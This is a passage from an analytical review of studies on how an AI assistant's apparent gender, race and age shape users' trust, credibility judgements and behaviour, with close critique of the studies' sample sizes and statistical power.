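| Han and colleagues, faces | Computer-generated face | Preferred feminine-looking managers | Little difference |

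These results do not fit together well. Han and colleagues attribute the difference between their two experiments to format, arguing that a face prompts people to think about gender more than a pronoun does. This is plausible, and they cite earlier research in which text-only chatbots often failed to trigger gender stereotypes. But the difference in format does not explain why winners preferred male managers in the earlier experiment and feminine-looking ones in the later one.

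Chance is the simplest explanation for the earlier result, given its small groups. Alternatively, participants in the larger text experiment may have relied less on stereotypes because they had all read something about the manager's ability. Feminine faces made this way may also look younger or friendlier, and winners may have been responding to that. For now, there is no good reason to believe that people generally hold a female AI manager to a harsher standard. They may do so in some settings, but the larger experiments did not find it.

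### When the task changes the verdict

Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine…*, varied an assistant's apparent gender and whether its task was stereotypically feminine or masculine. Participants rated the assistant's credibility, meaning its competence, trustworthiness and goodwill.

Participants did not prefer female assistants overall. They found assistants that seemed very feminine the most credible on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. Assistants that seemed masculine were about equally credible on both.

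The result resembles the 1997 experiment with male- and female-voiced tutors, but it is lopsided. Masculine assistants did not lose credibility on feminine tasks, as they should have if people simply wanted each task to go to the gender they associate with it. This may be because people treat a male assistant as the default, much as they tend to call ChatGPT male if they have to choose. They would then judge a male assistant on its answers, and think about gender only when an assistant is noticeably feminine.

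The finding depends on how feminine each participant thought the assistant was, which the researchers could influence but not control. People who see an assistant as very feminine may hold stronger views about gender, and those views could also lower their opinion of a woman's advice on a masculine subject. The task can affect the perception too, since people see even a plain text chatbot as more feminine when it gives emotional support.

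If the pattern is real, Emma would be the bank's most credible assistant for a customer coping with a bereavement and its least credible for one comparing mortgages, while James would do reasonably well at both. A bank that cared only about credibility would either give James the technical questions and Emma the sympathetic ones, or use James for everything. Critics of female assistants object to the first arrangement, in which women console and men advise. The second avoids portraying a woman as obedient, but it adds another male financial expert.

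### Labels, faces and bodies

The two experiments by Han and colleagues fit the idea that gender matters more as an assistant becomes more lifelike, from a label to a face to a full body, but the rest of the evidence does not. Bazazi and colleagues found a gap of 15 percentage points in cooperation with bots that had only an icon and a line of text, while Reina and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people masculine, feminine and neutral faces.

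A better explanation may be that people rely on gender more when they have little other information. In the cooperation game, participants' earnings depended on a stranger's move, and the label was nearly all the information they had for predicting it. The participants who read about a manager's ability had more relevant information, and gender no longer affected their ratings. If this is right, customers are most likely to rely on Emma's gender before she has answered anything, or when they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Few customers can check mortgage advice, for example.

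The task also matters. In the game, a female label helped the partner by attracting cooperation, because players had to predict what the partner would do next. Participants in the Johanna study had nothing to predict, because she had finished the work and could not retaliate. They only had to decide how much to keep. Without the benefit of being expected to cooperate, a female assistant may face only the disadvantage.

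That is a guess, and one part of the game data counts against it. Once players expected cooperation, they exploited female-labelled and male-labelled partners at the same rate, which suggests that they did not value female partners less. But the people who divided the 4 francs gave less to Johanna, which suggests that they valued her less. Her body and voice may have triggered a bias that a label cannot, or her avatar may have been less convincing.

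The Limerick experiment cannot show whether a body widens the gender gap, because only its human-like assistant came in male and female versions. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants Emma and others James, present each as a name, a voice, a face or a full avatar, and keep the task and the amount of money to divide the same. Such a study would need to be several times larger, because the researchers would be comparing the size of the gender gap across these forms. Until somebody runs it, a company that gives its assistant a lifelike body should not assume that its tests on a text chatbot named Emma still apply.

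## How an avatar's race changes the way people treat it

In *I'm Only Human?* (2023), Davis, Olsen and colleagues found that customers thought more highly of an assistant with a Black avatar than of the same assistant with a white one. They had expected the opposite, which is what would happen if people simply transferred their racial prejudices to machines.

### A sales bot that beat the stereotype

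Participants haggled with a chatbot over the price of a three-night stay in New York and could end the negotiation at any time. The bot behaved the same way with everyone, but its cartoon avatar had one of three colour schemes, suggesting a white, Black or Asian character. When asked about racial stereotypes beforehand, participants rated Black people as less competent than white people and Asian people as the most competent, as in earlier research.

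In the University of Georgia's *Racial stereotypes vary in digital interactions*, people who negotiated with a Black bot rated it more competent, warmer and more human than other participants rated the white or Asian bot. They were also more satisfied. Yet the participants had rated Black people as less competent shortly before.

Davis and colleagues explain the result with expectancy violations theory. In their account, participants expected little of a Black negotiator, were pleasantly surprised when the bot did well, and so rated it above the others. Vanessa Perry, one of the researchers, says in GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* (2023) that people rarely see Black men negotiate on behalf of companies. The bot also represented the owner of a short-term rental, so participants who think Black people are less likely to own property may have been impressed by its status.

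The researchers asked about stereotypes before the negotiation, which makes their explanation more persuasive than most uses of the theory. But they asked about people, and someone can hold the stereotype about Black people and still expect all sales bots to be equally good. If surprise explains the result, the participants with the lowest opinion of Black people should have been the most impressed by the Black bot, and a Black bot that negotiated badly should gain nothing, because it would confirm participants' low expectations. Every participant dealt with an equally capable bot, so the experiment cannot show how people would judge one that negotiated badly.

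### Other reasons for the high ratings

Some participants may have felt uneasy about having rated Black people as less competent and made up for it by praising the bot. This is more likely than that they praised it to look unprejudiced. Many probably guessed what the researchers were studying, because they had just answered questions about racial stereotypes, but people who cared strongly about looking unprejudiced would be unlikely to give those ratings. Researchers could test the first explanation by asking about stereotypes on a different day.

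The evidence from negotiations, where behaviour is harder to fake than a rating, is weaker. Davis and colleagues report only "some evidence" that people negotiated more favourably with the Black bot. Olsen, Perry and colleagues (2020), most of them from the same team, presented a conference poster on a study in which 441 people negotiated live with AI agents of different races. They measured the customer's opening offer, the length of the negotiation and the final outcome.

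Tiffany White, another member of the team, stresses novelty. According to Gies College of Business' *Gies research reveals AI chatbots influence racial stereotypes* (2023), White and her colleagues think participants were not used to Black avatars and found the conversation unusual, which may have made it feel more human. Novelty would also raise a mediocre bot's ratings, and its effect should fade as Black avatars become common. One short negotiation cannot distinguish the effect of novelty from surprise at a good performance.

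The cartoon itself could also explain the results. Recolouring one drawing keeps the hair, clothes and expression the same, but some colour schemes are more attractive than others. People may also be more relaxed about race when the character is obviously a drawing, so it is useful to compare these results with an experiment that used lifelike faces.

### A job interview with a lifelike avatar

Lau and colleagues used photorealistic avatars in their simulated interviews for a customer support job. A language model asked each of the 215 applicants four set questions, such as how they would handle a frustrated customer. It greeted applicants by name and could ask follow-up questions. Most interviews lasted about three minutes, and about 95 per cent of applicants identified the avatar's race and gender as the researchers had intended.

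Applicants rated the interviewer before they learned that it had rejected them. Their cognitive trust (belief that it was reliable and competent) averaged 5.64 out of 7 for the Black avatars and 5.28 for the white ones. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, between a small and a medium effect. Applicants who met a Black avatar were also more willing to have another AI interview and more comfortable with AI assessment.

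| Avatar | Cognitive trust (1 to 7) | Would do another AI interview (1 to 5) | Comfort with AI assessment (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | 5.79 | 4.16 | 4.08 |
| Black woman | 5.51 | 3.98 | 3.60 |
| White man | 5.18 | 3.59 | 3.32 |
| White woman | 5.38 | 3.82 | 3.42 |

Most of the gap in trust comes from the two male avatars. The Black man scored 0.61 points higher than the white man, while the Black woman scored only 0.13 higher than the white woman. Lau and colleagues used one avatar for each combination of race and gender, and they acknowledge that one face may have looked friendlier or more attractive than another. The Black man's higher score may therefore reflect that particular avatar rather than race.

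The interviews provide some evidence against the idea that people praised Black avatars to look unprejudiced. White applicants would presumably feel that pressure most. If only white applicants had favoured the Black avatars, applicants as a whole would have trusted interviewers of the other race more than those of their own. But matching the interviewer's race to the applicant's made almost no difference to trust, so Black and white applicants must have favoured the Black avatars by similar amounts. This estimate is rough, because in a sample of this size the two groups' preferences could still differ by about 0.6 points. The lack of a matching effect also counts against the suggestion, made by some in medicine, that giving users an avatar of their own race would win their trust.

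### How applicants explained the rejection

After the interview, the same avatar appeared in a recorded video and turned the applicant down. Race now affected how applicants explained the decision. Those whose interviewer was of another race agreed more that their ethnicity had influenced how the avatar treated them, averaging 2.19 out of 5, compared with 1.82 for those with an interviewer of their own race. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3, so applicants generally did not suspect racial bias.

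Lau and colleagues did not break this result down by the applicant's race. It may come mainly from Black applicants who were rejected by a white avatar and have good reason to think of discrimination by human employers. It may also come from white applicants who suspected a Black avatar of favouring its own group. A company would need to know which explanation is right before choosing a remedy.

The researchers also asked how fair the outcome was, and got a stranger result.

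| What the applicant shared with the avatar | Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Neither race nor gender | 2.90 |
| Gender only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Both | 2.92 |

Applicants who shared one trait gave the lowest fairness ratings. Social identity theory predicts that ratings rise with each shared trait, which would have placed this group between the other two. Lau and colleagues suggest, based on earlier psychological research on multiple identities, that people examine a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar traits more closely, but they did not test whether this explains their result.

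The Technical University of Munich's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color* does not warn that this finding is fragile. The gap between sharing one trait and sharing both or neither is 0.28 points, with a margin of error of about 0.26, so the true gap could be close to zero or as large as half a point. If it is 0.28, a repeat with the same number of people would detect it only slightly more than half the time. Reaching the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting it would take nearly 400 applicants.

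The number of tests is another reason for caution. Lau and colleagues ran 24 tests of the effects of matching, three on each of eight measures. About one would be significant by chance alone. Four were significant, including those on ethnic bias and fairness, but only narrowly, and none would remain so after a standard correction for 24 tests. The researchers also measured whether applicants thought the procedure, as distinct from the outcome, was fair, but they do not report in their main results how matching affected this.

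The averages also combine different encounters. Two races and two genders on each side make 16 possible pairings of applicant and avatar, with about 13 people in each. The "gender only" group includes Black women interviewed by a white female avatar and white men interviewed by a Black male avatar, and there is no way to tell whether both felt the same. The ethnic bias result is easier to believe because it fits a simple, familiar suspicion. The penalty for sharing one trait is an interesting hypothesis, but a hiring company should not choose its avatars based on it.

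### Six interviewers and no difference

An earlier interview experiment found no significant effect of race. *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (Biswas, Jung and colleagues, 2024) analysed the reactions of 218 people in Britain and the United States with experience of customer-facing work. Each had a practice screening interview with one of six realistic avatars, which were Black or white and male, female or non-binary. All six used the same script and accent. The avatar's race and gender made no significant difference to how fair participants found the interview, how warm, competent and present they found the interviewer, how much they worried about privacy, or how well they felt they had presented themselves.

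The experiment compared all six avatars in a single test, with about 36 people for each, and the researchers planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect. If the true gap between Black and white avatars was a third of a standard deviation, like the one in Lau's experiment, the test had less than an even chance of detecting it. But the six avatars' scores were even closer together than chance would usually make them, and a true gap of that size would rarely produce such similar scores. The experiment is therefore evidence against a general preference for Black interviewers, even though the test was weak.

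Differences in design might explain why the two results disagree. Biswas and colleagues assembled their interviews from recorded video clips, whereas Lau's interviewer replied in real time and may have seemed more like a person. Only Lau's applicants were rejected, which could explain why race affected their judgements of bias. The rejection cannot explain the difference in trust, because applicants rated trust before they heard the outcome. The simplest explanation is that Lau's Black male avatar was unusually appealing and that race alone has little effect on how people rate an interviewer.

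Biswas and colleagues found much larger differences between the applicants. On a scale of 1 to 7, Black men rated the interview's fairness at 6.09 and Black women at 5.94, compared with 5.50 for white men and 5.28 for white women. Black applicants may expect less prejudice from software than from a human recruiter, but the experiment had no human interviewer for comparison, so it could not test this.

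### Choosing a colour for a robot

Researchers who study robots also ask whether people see a machine with coloured plastic skin as having a race at all. In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2025) asked 421 Americans, split almost evenly between Asian, Black, Latino and white participants, to choose a robot for each of four jobs. They chose from pictures of six robots that differed only in colour. Four had skin tones taken from photographs of real people, and the other two were silver and teal.

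| Robot chosen | Hospital | Home tutoring | Construction | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 27.9% | 23.5% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Medium | 15.0% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Brown | 7.6% | 5.5% | 11.9% | 15.2% |
| Dark | 4.3% | 6.7% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Silver or teal | 45.1% | 55.1% | 52.5% | 48.7% |

Participants chose silver or teal robots about half the time, although these were only two of the six options. Their other choices followed occupational stereotypes, with light robots in the hospital and dark ones on the building site and the sports field. White participants were not the main source of this pattern, as only 17 per cent of them picked the light robot for the hospital, compared with 38 per cent of Asian and 36 per cent of Latino participants.

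These choices may reflect race, but also ordinary ideas about colour, since hospitals use a lot of white and dirt shows less on dark surfaces. He and colleagues expected race to matter more as the robots became more human in shape, from a machine without limbs to a full human figure. They found no statistical support for this, which suggests that many participants were choosing a colour rather than a race.

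In a second experiment, He and colleagues added pictures of human workers to the scenes and recruited 617 new participants. Some pictures fitted a stereotype, such as a Latino builder or an Asian tutor, and others did not, such as a white builder. Participants chose the robot whose skin tone matched the worker's 19.2 per cent of the time after a stereotypical picture and 6.9 per cent after an atypical one.

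Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* overstates the effect by reporting that people were nearly six times more likely to pick the matching robot. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 5.93, and the percentages differ by a factor of less than three.

Even that gap was mostly present when participants saw no pictures of human workers. The colours that matched the stereotypical pictures were brown for construction, light for the hospital, medium for tutoring and dark for sports. In the first experiment, which had no pictures of workers, participants already chose those colours 17 per cent of the time on average, and the colours that matched the atypical pictures about 8 per cent of the time. However, He and colleagues report that the pictures did shift choices in some settings, such as tutoring.

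In both experiments, the researchers also asked participants to explain their choices. *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) analyses the 4,146 answers. About 52 per cent of the reasons were practical, such as hiding dirt or looking sterile, and only 1.2 per cent mentioned identity or a stereotype. The researchers suspect that many of the practical reasons hide a bias that people do not notice in themselves, but acknowledge that they inferred this from the match between reasons and choices. Participants who said they chose a brown robot to hide dirt may have been giving their real reason.

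The answers show that people think about race when a robot looks human. The share who gave reasons such as "robots should not have human skin tones" rose from 2.5 per cent for the least human-like shape to 10.6 per cent for the most human-like. Black participants who chose dark robots gave practical reasons 75 per cent of the time, whereas Asian and white participants more often said that robots close to their own skin tone seemed friendly or calming. Companies that offer a range of skin tones therefore can't assume that every user will feel the same warmth towards an assistant that looks like them.

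### Researchers who disagree about race in robots

In 2018, Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues adapted a laboratory task in which participants have a split second to decide whether to shoot a figure that may be armed. People tend to shoot armed Black figures faster than armed white ones, and to decide not to shoot unarmed white figures faster than unarmed Black ones. Bartneck's participants showed the same bias with dark and light robots, but it disappeared when his team repeated the experiment with a brown robot added.

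Jaime Banks and Kevin Koban reported in 2022 that skin tone and gendered features had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped a humanoid robot. Participants seemed to stereotype it as a robot instead. Lionel Obadia, an anthropologist who observes how people interact with real robots in Europe and Asia, told Scientific American that he had not found race to be a significant factor in his fieldwork. He warns that results from online pictures may not hold for robots people meet in person.

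Some of this disagreement may come from how researchers present the colours. Participants in the job-choice experiments saw six robots side by side and knew they differed only in colour. Bartneck's first participants saw only dark and light robots, which made it easy to divide them into two groups. Customers usually meet only one assistant, so their reactions are probably closer to those in the interview experiments. Designers who choose an avatar from a catalogue, however, compare options much as participants in the robot experiments did. If they pick what seems to fit the job, they could put light-skinned assistants in clinics and dark-skinned ones in warehouses without any customer asking for it.

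### A partner who learned from Black or white players

In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025), Dulam and Dancy analysed how 935 Americans behaved when they played Pig Chase, a simple computer game, with an AI partner. A player and the AI could trap a pig together for 25 points, or the player could leave through an exit for 5. Every move cost a point. The researchers told some players that the AI had learned by watching Black people and others that it had learned from white people, in some cases with a photograph. They told a control group nothing about race. In reality, every AI used the same program to find the shortest path to the pig.

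The label hardly affected cooperation and had no significant effect on average scores. In every condition, players caught the pig in 60 to 70 per cent of rounds and took the exit in 9 to 12 per cent. Gender labels made a much bigger difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, but those participants had a new partner each round and little except the label to judge them by. The Pig Chase players spent 15 rounds with one partner and could see that it always headed for the pig.

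The label's effect on scores depended significantly on the player's own race. Participants who were Asian, of mixed race or from another group scored higher and described their partner more favourably when it had supposedly learned from white people than when it had supposedly learned from Black people. Black players rated the AI as intelligent regardless of how well they had scored with it. Dulam and Dancy suggest these players may have expected an AI to be less biased than a human, which is close to the guess about Biswas's Black applicants.

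It is hard to conclude more because the paper's account of the other groups is inconsistent. It concludes that every group preferred the partner with the white label, but according to the detailed results, white players reported slightly more cooperation from the one with the Black label. Each of the experiment's 21 combinations of label and player group had only 32 to 48 people, so small differences between them could easily be chance. Scores are also an imperfect measure of how people treat a partner, since they depend on how quickly a player works out the game.

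### What high ratings leave out

Davis's experiment shows most clearly that a high rating is not the same as fair treatment. If the researchers are right that surprise raised the Black bot's ratings, participants praised it because they held a stereotype that led them to expect less of a Black negotiator. A Black customer-service avatar could score well in satisfaction surveys for the same reason, then lose more goodwill than a white one after its first mistake, because the mistake would seem to confirm the stereotype. None of these experiments compared a good Black assistant with a bad one, so this risk is untested.

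Ratings can also miss differences in behaviour. Lau and colleagues cite a virtual-reality experiment by Peck and colleagues in which people's head and hand movements showed a racial bias that their shooting accuracy and reaction times did not. In Lau and colleagues' own study, applicants looked more at interviewers of another race, though it is unclear why. They suggest the applicants were being vigilant, but they also cite a study in which Israelis who looked longer at a Palestinian speaker had a better opinion of Palestinians.

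When researchers measure trust also affects what they find. If Lau's team had stopped after the interview, they would have reported high trust in every avatar and missed the suspicion of bias that followed the rejection. Companies often survey customers who have just got what they wanted. A bank that wants to know whether its assistant's apparent race affects how customers see it should also survey people whose loan applications it has refused.

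Good ratings for Black avatars may also give companies a commercial reason to use more of them, whether or not Black employees or customers benefit. Nils Olsen, who worked on the experiment with Davis, says companies are "strategically reintroducing" demographic traits that the early internet had made harder to see. Critics of invented Black characters such as Meta's Liv already object to companies using Black avatars in this way.

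### Who has not taken part

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people in the United States, Britain and Germany who took part online for a small payment. Lau and colleagues combined applicants from all three countries, although the history and meaning of race differ between them. Obadia objects that the debate relies too heavily on American ideas about race. In some countries, an avatar's skin colour may matter less than its accent or its apparent religion, caste or nationality, but these experiments did not vary any of those.

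Lau and Biswas tested only Black and white avatars, and Davis's team added an Asian one. None of the three studies used an avatar that participants were meant to see as Latino, Arab, South Asian or Indigenous. The robot experiments included Latino and Asian participants, but used only one skin shade for each group. Dulam and Dancy grouped Asian and mixed-race players with everyone else who was neither Black nor white, so we cannot tell from their results how any of these groups behaved. Lau's team excluded mixed-race people because their design required each applicant either to match the avatar's race or not.

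The interview studies also gave Black and white avatars the same voice or accent. This isolates the effect of appearance, but many listeners judge race from speech too. Some people who accept a Black avatar with a standard American voice might react differently to one that speaks African American English, so these results cannot reliably predict how users will treat an assistant with such a voice.

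## How the user's own gender and age change the result

In the invented trial of Emma and James, women and men had opposite preferences, which cancelled out in the average. Experiments with real people have produced similar patterns, although most of the experiments were small. When preferences split this way, no single avatar is best for everyone.

### Instructions after dental surgery

Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), in *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, asked 256 American adults, half of them women, to imagine having dental implant surgery. Each participant watched a short video in which a realistic AI avatar, either a woman or a man, explained how to look after the implant. Both avatars used the same script. Participants then rated how likely they were to follow the instructions, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely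 likely).

| Likelihood of following the instructions | Female avatar | Male avatar | Female minus male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.37 | 6.69 | −0.32 |
| Men | 6.28 | 6.10 | +0.18 |
| Both, weighted equally | 6.33 | 6.40 | −0.07 |

On average, the avatar's gender made almost no difference. But women leaned towards the male avatar and men slightly towards the female one, so the two groups' reactions differed by about half a point.

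The statistical evidence for this is borderline. If men and women really reacted alike, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in 25 (p = 0.04). The women's preference is right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and the men's could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). The other two measures, whether participants said they would return to the same dentist and how well they understood the video, showed no significant gap.

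The scores were also very high throughout, so an avatar could do little to improve them. Women who saw the male avatar gave such similar answers that nearly all of them must have chosen 6 or 7. Answers about the female avatar varied much more, which suggests that a few women gave very low ratings. If 64 women saw the female avatar, four of them choosing 2 instead of 7 would account for almost the whole gap and produce about as much variation as the researchers report. The result may therefore be poor evidence of how the typical woman responds.

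Benadof and colleagues suggest that women may have learned to associate medical authority with men. That is possible, but the women rated both avatars about equally for clarity, usefulness, appearance and confidence. The male avatar wore a jacket over a T-shirt and the female avatar wore a blouse, so the jacket may have made him look more official. The experiment did not include videos of real men and women, so it cannot show whether patients would react the same way to human staff.

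### An argument over a basketball shirt

In *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design*, Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch (2024) had 150 psychology students argue with an online seller, played by GPT-4, about a refund for a basketball shirt. Half the students used a plain chat box, and the other half faced an animated Black man who spoke, gestured and changed his expression. In each version, the seller was polite to some students and hostile to others.

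Before the argument, each student divided 100 points among four issues, including the refund and an apology. Hale and colleagues then scored the final deal by the student's own priorities, and a better deal improved the student's chance of winning $20. They found no significant effect of gender on these scores, but women and men differed in how they felt about the negotiation afterwards.

| Rating after the negotiation (1 to 7) | Women, chat box | Women, male body | Men, chat box | Men, male body |
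|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | 5.12 | 4.69 | 4.89 | 5.33 |
| Fairness of the process | 5.18 | 4.66 | 5.00 | 5.54 |
| Relationship with the seller | 3.55 | 3.14 | 3.27 | 4.22 |

The paper reports that women performed worse against the avatar with the male body and men performed better, but "performance" here means how they felt about the deal, not how much it was worth. Those feelings still matter to a company, because a customer who got a refund but found the process unfair may not come back.

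The average fairness rating also depended on who took part. Students overall rated the chat box slightly fairer than the male body (5.09 against 4.92), a difference that was just significant. But 62 per cent of them were women. The body lowered women's ratings by 0.52 points and raised men's by 0.54, so the difference would have disappeared with equal numbers of women and men. A company testing the same two designs on a mostly male group would have concluded that customers prefer the body.

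Hale and colleagues cannot say which feature of the seller caused the split. Every embodied seller was a Black man, so women may have reacted to his gender, his race or the presence of a body. They also mention Nag and Yalçın's explanation that women see gender-ambiguous agents as more cooperative while men prefer agents with a clear gender. The students thought they were negotiating with another participant, so customers who know they are talking to software may react less strongly.

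The two experiments do not show that women generally like or dislike male avatars. The avatar's role probably matters at least as much as its gender. A male presenter may have seemed authoritative when he gave medical instructions, and a male seller may have seemed intimidating when he refused a refund. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, women cooperated more with AI partners labelled female.

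### Apologies and interruptions

In *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, Amama Mahmood and Chien-Ming Huang of Johns Hopkins University recorded how people behaved when a voice assistant made a mistake. Twenty-one women and 19 men each ordered shopping from six assistants with feminine, masculine or ambiguous voices. A hidden experimenter operated the speaker. Each assistant was set up to mishear one item, for example by confusing "flour" with "flower", and then either apologised or offered a $10 credit.

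Men interrupted the assistant during its mistake 19.8 per cent of the time and women 9.6 per cent. This finding is based on 33 interruptions, 21 by men and 12 by women. The assistant's voice made no significant difference. The blog post *Should Chatbots Have A Gender* reports that men are more likely to interrupt an assistant with a female persona, but this experiment did not find that.

Men averaged 1.08 smiles, laughs or gestures when the assistant had a feminine voice and 0.53 when it had a masculine one. The gap was widest when the assistant apologised (1.47 against 0.61). Women showed no comparable difference.

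The conclusion in the paper's abstract that men preferred apologetic feminine assistants is too strong. The effect of the voice's gender on ratings of warmth, competence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between men and women. Some of the reactions, such as throwing up the hands, also expressed confusion. An average of 1.47 reactions across 19 men is only about 28 in total, and one participant laughed 13 times at the assistants that apologised, so a single person could shift the result a lot.

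Participants of both genders were more satisfied with the credit than with the apology. After a mistake, a shop will probably gain more from giving a refund than from choosing the right voice for each customer.

### A health coach in virtual reality

Supporters of matching expect people to respond best to someone like themselves. Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, tested this with an AI health coach named Jack or Jane. Forty people, mostly students, met a coach of their own or the opposite gender in a virtual living room. They spent about five minutes getting to know the coach and another five discussing health and nutrition. The researchers also matched the coach's race to the participant's as closely as they could.

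Matching the coach's gender to the user's did not make people like the coach more. Women liked their coaches better than men did, whether they met Jack or Jane. Headsets recorded where participants looked, and men looked at Jane for about 23 percentage points more of the conversation than at Jack. Women looked at Jack slightly more than at Jane, but that difference could be due to chance. Men with Jack stood out because they looked at their coach much less than women looked at either one.

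Lim and colleagues suggest that physical attraction may explain this, because they had given all the coaches conventionally attractive faces and bodies. Looking at a coach for longer does not necessarily mean trusting it or taking its advice. To measure behaviour, the researchers offered each participant a snack afterwards and noted whether they chose a healthy one. People who had talked to a coach of the opposite gender chose healthy snacks slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

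The researchers excluded three non-binary participants from these comparisons, which left 37 people across four pairings, or about nine in each. That was too few to learn much about matching.

### How many people it takes

The difference between women's and men's reactions is an interaction, and measuring it takes about four times as many people as measuring an average difference. If customers trust James more than Emma by 0.35 standard deviations (the size of the women's preference in the dental experiment), the bank needs about 128 customers for each assistant, or 256 in all, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting this. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance variation in the estimate, will then be 0.125 standard deviations, and the true difference is 2.8 times that, as 80 per cent power requires.

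If the true gap between women's and men's reactions is also 0.35, the same 256 customers, half of them women, give a standard error for the gap that is twice as large, at 0.25. The gap is then only 1.4 standard errors, so the bank has about a 29 per cent chance of detecting it. To get back to 80 per cent, it needs 1,024 customers.

Gaps are easier to detect when the two groups have opposite preferences. If women prefer James by 0.35 and men prefer Emma by 0.35, the gap is 0.70 and 256 people are enough. If women prefer James by 0.35 and men prefer him by half as much, the gap is 0.175 and the bank needs about 4,100 people. Researchers are therefore more likely to find reversals than modest differences, even if modest differences are more common.

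Small samples also exaggerate the effects that researchers do find. With 256 people, a gap has to reach about 0.49 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true gap were 0.35, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 40 per cent. Benadof and colleagues found a gap of 0.53, just above the threshold. Even if the true gap is 0.53, another experiment of the same size would detect it only a little more than half the time.

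Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had far fewer participants in *The Interplay of Gender and Anthropomorphism in AI Avatar Design*. They tested a financial assistant in Hong Kong on 14 people aged 21 to 28, seven of whom saw female avatars and seven male ones. The avatar's gender had no significant effect on trust or emotional engagement. But with seven people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, twice what researchers conventionally call large. Chen and colleagues advise caution about the sample, but they still conclude that gender has "minimal impact" on users' perceptions in professional settings, which a study this small cannot establish.

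Only three women saw the female avatars and three saw the male ones, which is too few to compare men's and women's scores. The interviews are more useful. Most participants said the avatar's gender made little difference, but several found female avatars familiar because many bank assistants they meet are women. A few associated male avatars with authority on investments.

The table gives the smallest gap between men's and women's reactions that each experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting. These are rough calculations from the sample sizes. The table omits the Johns Hopkins study because each participant heard every voice, which lets a small sample detect smaller differences.

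| Experiment | People analysed | Smallest gap it could reliably detect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Dental instructions | 256 | 0.7 |
| Basketball shirt | 148 | 0.95 |
| Virtual-reality coach | 37 | 1.8 or more |
| Hong Kong financial assistant | 14 | More than 3 |

None of these experiments could reliably detect a gap of 0.35. When such an experiment finds no difference between men and women, it has usually ruled out only a very large one.

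### Older and younger users

There is even less evidence on age. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026) cites reviews of voice interface studies in the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research. The reviews found that 97 per cent of the publications did not consider age.

The clearest experiment on users' age varied the assistant's style rather than its gender or race. In *Age-Related Differences in the Evaluation of a Virtual Health Agent’s Appearance* (Straßmann, Krämer and colleagues, 2020), 84 students (average age 24) and 46 older people (average age 71) filled in a health diary with a virtual assistant. The assistant was a cartoon human, a more realistic human, a cartoon robot or just a voice. It used the same voice each time, and a hidden researcher controlled what it said.

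| Trust in the assistant (1 to 5) | Older people | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon human | 3.79 | 2.19 |
| More realistic human | 2.44 | 3.18 |
| Cartoon robot | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Voice only | 3.00 | 3.12 |

The cartoon human had the highest average trust among older people and the lowest among students. The same was true of intention to use the assistant. Across both groups, the cartoon human averaged 2.70 for intention to use, almost the same as the robot and the voice (both 2.72), but older people gave it an average of 3.58 and students 2.19.

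The older people's reaction was unexpected, because the researchers had predicted that older people would like both human figures, and in earlier interviews by members of the same team, older people had said that cartoon characters were for children. In a separate experiment by Benadof and colleagues, 650 adults aged 44 on average were less willing to follow dental instructions from a cartoon presenter than from a filmed woman. Only about 12 older people saw each design in Straßmann's study, so a few who especially liked the cartoon could have raised its scores.

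Age may not be the cause either. Nearly two thirds of the students had used a virtual agent before, compared with 13 per cent of the older people. Newcomers may be pleased that a cartoon can talk to them at all, while people with more experience may expect better. If so, the difference between the age groups should shrink as today's users grow older, and a company would do better to ask customers about their experience than about their age.

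*Look who's talking*, from the University of Twente in the Netherlands, describes Silke ter Stal's doctoral research on health coach avatars. She first showed people still pictures of eight coaches who were young or old, male or female, and presented as peers or experts. People tended to prefer the young women to the old men, and also favoured coaches similar to themselves in age and gender. This suggests that people like a matching coach better at first glance.

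The preference had little effect once people used the coaches. In a laboratory test, ter Stal, Broekhuis and colleagues had 20 people with an average age of 72 use both an old male agent and a young female one (*Embodied Conversational Agent Appearance for Health Assessment*). The old man seemed more authoritative, but the researchers found no other differences. Participants said the agent added nothing to the health application. The two agents differed in both age and gender, so either could explain why the man seemed more authoritative. A sample of 20 would also miss most small effects.

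Ter Stal then studied older adults who used several coaches at home. They were no more satisfied with coaches that resembled them in age and gender, either at first or after long use, and their preferences changed over time. In another home study, patients with heart and lung disease became less likely to follow the coach's advice after three weeks because they found its messages impersonal and its feedback inappropriate.

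Other experiments give only partial evidence on the effect of the user's age. Edwards and colleagues' experiment on an older-sounding AI instructor tested only students. *Optimizing appreciation and persuasion of embodied conversational…* reports that 732 older adults preferred an agent whose appearance suited the health topic, but did not test younger adults. *Moe-Phobia*, a study of agents drawn in the style of Japanese comics, found only weak correlations between participants' ages and their ratings, all below 0.3.

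None of these studies randomly assigned younger and older users to a younger or older avatar and then measured whether they followed its advice. Designers who choose a young avatar for young customers and an older one for older customers are therefore relying mostly on first impressions.

### One avatar, a matched avatar, a menu or none

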